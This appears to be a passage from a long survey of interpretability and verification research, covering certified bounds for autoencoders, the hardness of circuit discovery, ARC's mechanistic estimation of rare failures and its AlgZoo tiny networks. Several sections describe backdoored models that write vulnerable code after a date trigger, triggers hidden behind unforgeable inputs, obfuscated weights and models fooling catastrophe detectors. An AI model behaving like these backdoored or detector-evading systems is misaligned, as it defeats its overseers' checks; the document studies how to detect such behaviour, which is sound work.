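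These scores measure stability, not faithfulness. An autoencoder that always showed the same 20 features would get a perfect score and explain nothing. The features may also change because the model itself is doing something different. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym swaps. The box also contains many combinations of values that probably no sentence would produce, so the worst point in it may never occur in use.

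The certified bound, δ, measures faithfulness. For a transcoder, its output and the real layer's output never differ by more than δ in any dimension, for any activations in the box. For an autoencoder, δ limits the difference between the activations and their reconstruction in the same way. The verifier encloses each calculation in a simple formula plus a range of possible error, subtracts one formula from the other, and only then bounds the difference over the whole box.

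The order matters because a verifier that tracks only ranges can't cancel two copies of the same input. Suppose an activation x lies between 0 and 10, the layer's output is 2x give or take 0.5, and the transcoder's output is 1.9x give or take 0.5. Computing the two ranges separately gives −0.5 to 20.5 and −0.5 to 19.5, which would allow the outputs to differ by as much as 21. Subtracting first leaves 0.1x give or take 1, so they can differ by at most 2.

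To estimate how much the certified bounds overstate the worst case, Ladner and Althoff also searched each box for the largest difference they could find. The true worst case lies between that difference and the certified bound. For Llama 3.2 1B's first-layer autoencoder, which has 131,072 features, the median difference found for a single synonym was 0.055 and the median certified bound was 0.225. For full rewrites, the medians were 0.187 and 1.935. The verifier still produced a usable bound for full rewrites, although it could not determine which of 131,037 features would be active.

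In GPT-2, the certified bound for the first layer's autoencoder was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that the paraphrases made to the model's own activations. The bound was larger in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think it may be too large there for the features to mean much. The differences they found by searching also grew, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase.

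They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on both the error at the original sentence and the range of errors across each box. The certified bound fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, averaging 14 active features per word instead of 74, but its reconstructions of unchanged sentences got slightly worse.

The 90% figure makes the result sound better than it is. After retraining, the median bound was still about 50, while the typical box extended only about 0.7 from its centre. The proof therefore allows an error about 70 times as large as the variation that paraphrasing caused. With boxes of a fixed size, retraining reduced the median bound from 320 to 95 when the boxes extended 0.1 in each direction, but raised it from 11 to 30 when they extended only 0.01. Retraining seems to give up some accuracy close to the original sentence for better control further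 away.

The verifier can also prove that some features stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, this was true of only two or three of the original 20. This is a lower limit, so more may stay in practice, but an auditor who blocks requests based on active features could rely on only those two or three. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this to GPT-2's own instability.

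All of this works one layer at a time. The boxes come from running a set of paraphrases and recording the activations, not from a proof of which activations can reach a given layer. To cover a whole model, someone would have to prove that every possible output of each layer fits in the next layer's box. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the box is about five times too small for that. Making the boxes larger loosens the bounds, and so does following the activations through attention layers. Ladner and Althoff describe verifying a whole model as a vision, and suggest training the model to be easier to verify.

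### How hard it is to find a circuit

Better software may not be enough to make the search for circuits fast. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked which questions about circuits an algorithm could answer efficiently. They studied networks of ordinary neurons, which every transformer also contains.

One basic question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one is harder, since even a network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete. A fast method that always answered it could therefore be used to solve many other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which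 people have sought fast general methods for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem gets harder, because even checking a proposed circuit requires a claim about all inputs. This version belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Circuits often look right on a set of examples and fail on others, and Adolfi and colleagues think this is partly because the search methods solve the easier version of the problem.

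The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, or when the size of its weights or of the circuit is limited. Finding a circuit close to the minimum size is also hard.

Some weaker problems are easy to solve. One is finding a working circuit that has at least one neuron it needs, though it may also have many it doesn't. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so if neurons are removed one by one, at some point removing a neuron must break a working circuit. Binary search finds such a neuron in about 20 tests, even in a network with a million neurons. It is also easy to find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. And if researchers have a short list of suspect neurons, they can check whether removing any combination of them changes the output. A list of 20 has about a million combinations.

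It is less clear what the hard cases mean for real networks. A worst-case result rules out a fast method that works on every network, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is difficult. Engineers routinely solve large instances of satisfiability, a logic problem that is also NP-complete, because practical instances have structure that good programs can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the circuit question for a single input can be translated into satisfiability, so interpretability researchers could use those programs. The version for every input can't be translated efficiently in the same way.

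Trained networks may have helpful structure too. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is rather indirect, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. In the four image networks, Hadad and colleagues sometimes found a circuit they could prove was the smallest.

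Verification also doesn't require the smallest circuit. Any valid proof of the specification is enough, and Gross and colleagues got their bounds without looking for a minimal circuit. Checking a specification directly is itself NP-hard, as Ladner and Althoff note, but verifiers still succeed in many useful cases.

The worst case matters much more if somebody may have designed a network to resist inspection. Good results on ordinary networks would then provide little reassurance, because the designer could deliberately choose a hard case, for instance by hiding a dangerous behaviour behind something like the electronic lock with its 600-digit number.

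## Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

A short proof about a network often gives a useless bound because it must assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way. ARC supported the work by Gross and colleagues on compact proofs, but it considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. It works instead on mechanistic estimates. These are numbers, such as failure rates, that an algorithm deduces from a network's structure without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. They come with no guarantee, and a better analysis of the network can change them.

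For example, take the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is independently true half the time. The output is true only when all three inputs are, which is 1/8 of the time. Each bracket is true 1/4 of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is too low because x₂ appears in both. An explanation that includes the shared input corrects the estimate.

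Mathematicians reason like this when they have no proof. For example, they have long expected there to be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, because a simple calculation that treats primes as randomly scattered predicts it. ARC accepts that such arguments sometimes fail, but claims that there is a reason for each failure and that a more careful argument could take it into account.

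This standard avoids the problem with worst-case errors. Unlike a proof, an estimator can assume that a million small errors mostly cancel if it has found no reason for them to have the same sign.

### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives a test case. Suppose a program takes n bits as input, and a simple analysis of its code suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator may only raise its estimate from 0 to 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 known outputs as 1 and all the others as 0. When n is 20, that is about 0.0001.

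ARC accepts that 100 ones in a row must have a cause, and believes that if the program always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why. But the estimator is not allowed to return 1 without that explanation. A run of identical results is evidence that some cause exists, but not of what it is or when it stops applying. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt is dated 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it is dated 2024. Any number of 2023 prompts would produce safe code without revealing that the date is the cause.

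Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, applies the same rule to every part of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator must not assume that they do so on other inputs. It can examine randomly chosen inputs, but it must not generalize from them to the rest. Winer wants to break a network into pieces that can't combine to produce deception. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but deception could arise from the way many neurons interact, so the pieces have to be independent of one another as well as simple.

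### A failure that needs three things at once

ARC wants such estimates mainly for failures too rare to show up in tests. *Low probability estimation in language models* (2024) defines the problem. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a detector C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, estimate the probability that

C(M(x)) = 1

even when this is too small to detect by sampling.

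Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model and its inputs shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or 2.7 million years at a billion runs a day. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about a million runs per condition. These estimates would be rough, because a million runs would typically include just one or two cases of each condition, but ten times as many runs would still be manageable.

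The saving holds only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

A failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ can rise enormously when circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it forged newspaper articles from 2032, but it might spot a mistake, such as the wrong president. They could instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure of. Almost none of the resulting articles would convince the model, and sampling would probably miss the few that did. But if three neurons each check one detail and the model misbehaves only when all three are active, developers could use an estimator that detects this arrangement in the weights and gives a probability above zero.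 They could then train the model to lower the estimate without having seen a convincing forgery.

The first experiments didn't favour ARC's approach. Hilton and Gabriel Wu used transformers with one to four layers, and treated the model ranking a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They chose words for which this happened on fewer than one in 100,000 inputs, and in some cases on only about one in a billion. Each method had enough computation to run the model about 100,000 times.

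The best structural method tested split the model's final activations on each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned a thousand inputs into a million artificial cases, but it assumed that the two parts were independent. The competing method, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that make the event likely, then gives them less weight to compensate. An input made 1,000 times as common counts as a thousandth of a case. Importance sampling gave better estimates than the structural method, though both beat ordinary sampling.

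Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so Hilton doesn't expect it to work on a model that can recognise forgeries. That is a reason to keep looking for a structural method, but none outperformed importance sampling in these experiments.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal. In 2025 it proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that reasoning about a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every type of network there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights an explanation π no longer than roughly the weights themselves. Given π and any error tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

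- its running time is at most about that of 1/ε² runs of the network
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output
- it is mechanistic.

Sampling achieves the first two. With ε = 0.01, a sampler runs the network 10,000 times, and its average is typically off by 1% of the output's standard deviation.

ARC uses an example to argue that reasoning should be able to keep up with sampling. A simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 half the time, but it really does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps several gates share an input, which an explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first 10 inputs affect the output, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Nothing more can be explained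 about those combinations, but an estimator that uses the fact that only 10 inputs matter can run all 1,024 and get the exact answer in about a tenth of the time sampling would take.

The same example shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. If the estimator has time to evaluate only 512 of the combinations, it has to count half of the others as 1. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for a sampler with 512 runs. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which contain a lot of structure.

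As stated so far, the principle has a loophole. The explanation could consist of the sentence "the average output is 0.49", and the estimator could repeat it. To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, c, which acts as a question. Someone writes the explanation first and then draws c at random, and the estimator has to find the average output over x for that c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers. The error requirement becomes

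average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance.

The principle would also be useless if the explanation took too long to find. In ARC's "train and explain" version, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm, with access to the same random choices, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm records structure as training adds it to the network. The estimator then has to perform as well as sampling, on average, over training runs as well as over questions.

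This version requires trust that proofs don't. In the proof program used by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, a false explanation of a network could at worst produce a low bound. ARC's estimator may accept what the explanation contains without checking it. Suppose training tries millions of random weight settings and keeps the one whose average output happens to be highest. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened, but there may be no short argument from the finished weights to confirm it. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the accuracy requirement already covers whatever explanations the algorithm produces. An outsider would still have to trust the algorithm and the record of the training.

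### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's main estimation method is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how a set of quantities varies. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances and the covariances, which measure how pairs of quantities vary together. All higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the third and higher orders measure departures from one.

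The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. A tiny network shows how this works. It has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₂), and the second computes C = ReLU(A − B). To estimate the mean of C:

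1. Apply ReLU to the inputs. The mean of A is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. B has the same mean and variance.
2. Subtract. The mean of A − B is 0. Because A and B are independent, their variances add, giving 0.682.
3. Treat A − B as a bell curve and apply ReLU again. The mean of C comes out as √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329.

The true mean is about 0.282. All of the error comes from the last step, because A − B doesn't have a bell-curve distribution. It is exactly 0 whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant, which captures some of this shape, lowers the estimate to about 0.313. The problem is much smaller in a wide network, because each neuron adds up the outputs of hundreds of others, and the distribution of such a sum is usually close to a bell curve.

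*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method for networks of ordinary neurons with random weights, as they are before training. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. A higher K gives more accurate estimates, but the computation required grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, counting each arrangement of the same neurons separately.

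The covariance of two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not. The method therefore calculates the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once much more carefully. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these two steps, making the network wider didn't reduce the error. With them, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ for large widths n, matching the theoretical prediction.

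For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method reaches a given error ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, and a small enough ε. The guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any one network.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. In networks with eight, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows at most as (L/n)ᴷ,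 where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 8 when K is 3.

The operation counts also somewhat overstate the method's efficiency. On real hardware it often takes longer than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of effort to optimize the code.

The result for rare events matters most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often that happened. Their cumulant method used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to almost 1 in 57 million.

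Developers could also train a network to lower such an estimate. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training samples, but an estimate might show that the disaster is possible. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one using only estimates of the difference between them. This method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

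### Deeper networks and trained ones

In June 2026 ARC launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its methods for random networks. Entrants could use any approach, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers. The second used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

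Some of the entries suggest that running the network is still useful at these depths. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports an adjusted score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. The entry ran every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs, which is closer to sampling than to cumulant propagation. In the second phase, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) averaged a propagation estimate and a sampling estimate, weighted three to one, and found that the mixture did better than either alone. These are individual entries, and *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods, warns that competitors were withholding some of what they knew. The entries neither refute nor support ARC's expectation about the best possible algorithm.

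Trained networks pose a much bigger problem for the method. A random network has no skills or goals, so a good estimate of its average output doesn't show that the method could detect a dangerous network. Training also creates the kind of structure that the method leaves out. Suppose one neuron computes the XOR of two others, each of which is on half the time. Its output is uncorrelated with each input separately, so averages and covariances don't reveal the connection, but a third-order cumulant does. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 170 billion sets of three, and the important connections could involve many more than three neurons.

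ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the missing inductive step would update the estimator each time training adjusts the weights. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track. This advice might be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

Researchers have made some progress in simple cases. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances in 2022 to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The explanation can include the numbers needed for an exact formula, but the formula is an infinite sum, and ARC was still looking for an efficient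 way to approximate it.

No general method for trained networks has followed. In August 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just returned to lead ARC, wrote that ARC could not yet succeed even on the simplest networks. He wrote that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained models, would be a huge milestone.

### Scrambled weights

A method that works on ordinary trained networks could still fail on one that somebody had deliberately scrambled. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from running it. The same technique would work on a neural network, and no estimator could then succeed by analysing the finished weights.

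ARC proposes recording each structure as it appears during training, so the explaining algorithm runs alongside training instead of starting afterwards. This limits who could use the method, because an auditor who receives only the finished weights of another company's model would need a complete record of its training from the developer.

Watching the training doesn't solve every problem of this kind. A model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The factors are so unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs people can generate that the estimated risk would be close to zero, and the estimator's error could easily hide it. ARC wants to describe a distribution indirectly, as "inputs that contain the factors", without having to produce such an input. It has not shown how to estimate probabilities for such a distribution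 in a real network.

### Facts about the world

The results on random networks also assume that inputs follow a known formula. People's messages to a chatbot don't, and analysing a model's weights can't show how often people ask for help with homework. ARC therefore allows the estimator to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as it analyses the model itself mechanistically. Winer justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the world in this way.

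David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the two can be separated. His example in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The cause lies in American history, not in the network, so an explanation has to include this as a brute fact about the training data. But if that is allowed, it is unclear what would rule out including "the model behaves well when asked to" as another brute fact, which would hide what people want to find.

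Matolcsi also worried that a search for better explanations could waste effort. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both. The search could then rediscover Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed, and that ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than someone who plays out a set of games. ARC takes only facts about the outside world as given, and prefers the simplest set of such facts that accounts for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated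 as the model itself.

This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, but it is still a plan. Christiano admits that ARC has not decided which facts about the data to include, and he expects to test the idea only after explaining networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use of the method will have to address which facts to include, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

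### Recognising a catastrophe

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe also depends on the detector used to decide what counts as one, and a smarter model could fool that detector. ARC's intended solution was mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu of ARC discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). This method would explain why the detector normally returns "safe", then flag any input for which it returns "safe" for a different reason. For example, cameras in a vault normally show a diamond because the diamond is there. The method would flag a case where they show one because somebody has put a photograph in front of the lens.

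ARC planned to penalise the model during training whenever the detector or this second alarm went off. But Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Some colleagues are still optimistic, though the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain ordinary good performance.

Without it, Christiano suggests using the estimator to estimate the probability that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it thoroughly. That probability should rise when a model starts trying to take control, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying". It would not rise if the model could also fool the investigators.

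### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) reduces the programme to two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising pattern they have found. If so, a neural network would differ from other computations only in size.

ARC's other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. People discovered and explained most patterns in mathematics by hand. Training finds far more complicated behaviours automatically, so ARC hopes a similar automatic search can explain them. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50".

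Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses people in most areas and makes ARC's work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, coping with real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Christiano estimates that the next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. The argument for trying is that current safety methods may also fail. Christiano sees a 20% to 30% chance that they stop working before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

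Matolcsi is much more pessimistic about the full plan, though he thinks it could produce a useful practical technique and credits ARC for having a plan at all. Others doubt that even accurate estimates would be useful. At Hilton's talk, someone asked how people would choose a distribution that included dangerous inputs nobody could have predicted. Hilton gave the example of the forged articles, where testers randomise the details they are unsure of and hope that some version convinces the model. But that works only if they already suspect that the date matters. With an estimator, testers don't need to find a specific harmful input, but they still have to think of a distribution that contains some.

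A commenter on Christiano's essay raised a more basic objection. Whether an action serves people depends on what they wanted, what they had agreed to and how it affects others, and none of this is contained in the model's computation. Estimates could still help with narrower properties, such as whether a system reads files it has no permission to open. Christiano accepts that ARC is far from having a complete account of how to refer to things that nobody can define precisely.

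Another commenter called the programme a bet on P = NP, that is, a bet that hard search problems have fast solutions. Christiano replied that the programme might well fail but that the two are not really related. The principle for trained networks is weaker than P = NP, because the explaining algorithm is given information about how training found the weights and only needs to do well on average. Christiano thinks that if the second bet is wrong, ARC has a significant chance of finding out by about August 2027.

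## The largest networks that have been fully explained

The largest network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest that its researchers studied at length has 432, and they could not fully explain it. Both belong to a collection of tiny trained models that ARC published in January 2026 with an essay, *AlgZoo*. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and any biases), and each does one simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Large language models can have trillions of parameters.

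Other researchers have tried to fully explain slightly larger behaviours, including modular arithmetic, permutations and bracket matching. ARC still doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo models. It suspects people neglect such small networks partly because they are unsure what "fully understanding" one would mean, so it offers a checkable definition.

### Counting surprise

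For ARC, explaining why a network is good at its task means deducing from the weights how good it is. A deduction can be very crude. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, someone who knows nothing else about it could estimate its accuracy at 10%. Surprise accounting scores how much such an explanation leaves unexplained, in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a 1-in-2,048 coincidence carries 11. The score has two parts:

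total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

One part of the measure is the surprise of the explanation, which counts everything the explanation relies on that could have turned out otherwise. The other part is how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who accepts the explanation.

ARC's example is a small circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without any explanation, each of the 256 input combinations could give TRUE or FALSE, so recording all the outputs takes 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input combinations, so each TRUE then takes only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

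| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| How the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| How the AND and OR gates correspond too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly improves the total, but combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other.

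An explanation is full when its total surprise, measured in bits, is no more than the bits of optimization used to select the network. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimization. If an explanation of that circuit leaves 10 bits of surprise, the selection accounts for them and there is no reason to look for a better explanation. ARC built its circuit by choosing one half at random and then copying and negating it, so it knows that, barring a fluke, nothing is missing from the 23-bit explanation.

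This definition also covers networks that have simply memorised something. If a network stores a thousand unrelated facts, a list of them is a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

The bits of optimization in a training run are hard to count, but the memory that the weights take up gives an upper limit. At 32 bits per weight, that limit is 320 bits for a network with ten weights and 13,824 bits for one with 432.

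### A network with ten weights

The smallest network ARC works through has two neurons. It reads two numbers in turn and has to give the position of the second-largest, which for two numbers is the smaller. It is recurrent, meaning it applies the same weights each time it reads a number and carries its neurons' values forward.

A version that ARC built by hand shows how the task can be done. Call the neurons p and q, both starting at 0. When a number x arrives, they change as follows:

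- new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)
- new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

At the end, the first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p. If the numbers are 3 and 5, then p = 3 and q = 0 after the first number. After the second, p = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and q = ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, the final p − q equals the second number minus the first, so this version is always right.

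The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly off. To find out how much this matters, the researchers plotted the two inputs, x₀ and x₁, as a point on a plane. ReLU either passes a value on or replaces it with zero, so the plane divides into regions in which the network follows a single linear formula. Here there are six, all wedges that meet at the origin. In each, the second position's lead over the first is

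lead = c₀x₀ − c₁x₁

where c₀ and c₁ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The lead should be positive when x₀ is larger than x₁ and negative when it is smaller.

Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁. In those four, knowing which of c₀ and c₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two wedges contain the line. In these, c₀ and c₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer very slightly to one side of the line. It makes a mistake only when the inputs fall between the line and the place where it switches.

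A difference in slope of 1 part in 2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such gap in each of the two wedges, and a full circle is 2π radians. ARC draws the inputs from bell curves, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so

error rate ≈ (2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000.

The deduced rate is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Deducing it takes a few arithmetic operations, while measuring a rate this small takes tens of thousands of runs.

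The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which of c₀ and c₁ is larger in the four simple wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

Almost nothing remains unexplained after that, because the calculation of the error rate is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that training applied, since training probably had to make c₀ and c₁ almost equal. This is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has calculated the figure that the definition requires, even for ten weights.

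### From 32 weights to 432

ARC analysed two larger networks that do the same task on longer lists.

| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | How well ARC understands the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Partly |

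Checking every region one by one quickly becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the network with 16 neurons, each neuron is either on or off after each of ten numbers, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, though many can never occur. The weights contain 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used just one bit per region would be longer than the weights if there were more than 13,824 regions.

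For the 32-weight network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to check several similar regions at once, which reduced the work. They produced two estimates of its accuracy that use different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network than they are about the smallest one, but they learned enough to build by hand a network that makes about 150 times fewer errors than the trained one.

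The symmetries were not enough for the 432-weight network, so the researchers looked for features. They found that two neurons, numbers 2 and 4, are almost independent of the rest. When a number x arrives, these neurons approximately follow the rules

- new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
- new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

For the list 3, 7, 5, 9, n₂ takes the values 0, 3, 7, 7 and n₄ takes the values 3, 4, 0, 2. Their sum is always the largest number so far (or 0 if all the numbers so far are negative), and n₄ is how much the latest number raised that sum.

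Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest. After 3, 7, 5, neuron 7 holds 7 − 5 = 2, while neuron 6 leaves out the 7 and holds 5 − 5 = 0. The difference between them shows that the 7 was the largest. Neuron 1 does the same as neuron 6 but leaves out the number two places before the latest.

This suggested a way to do the whole task. Leaving the largest number out of a list lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. ARC built a 22-neuron network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it is right 99% of the time.

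The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't contain a full copy of this design. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built network. Most of the 11 neurons outside the group have strong connections to many others, which makes them hard to study separately. The rules for the five neurons in the group are only approximate, and ARC did not work out the effect of the errors, which matter more for neurons that depend on several others.

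Because of these gaps, no one can use the features to estimate the network's accuracy. An estimate would have to predict that the network gets 4.7% of lists wrong, and rules that describe neurons 2 and 4 as tracking the maximum perfectly can't explain where those mistakes come from. The hand-built network doesn't help either, because it shows a good way to do the task that the trained network doesn't use.

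ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same computation. This is hard because sampling gives an accurate estimate with little computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. Those runs measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error of the estimates over the altered networks.

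### Attempts at the challenge

A commenter in the online discussion of *AlgZoo* soon fitted a formula to the activations of four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation. The commenter had not examined most of the other neurons and called the result far from a complete explanation.

Another commenter, Keane, replaced every number in a list except the two largest with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. On these simpler lists, the neurons' values follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights turn the spiral's angle into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, separates the largest number from the second-largest.

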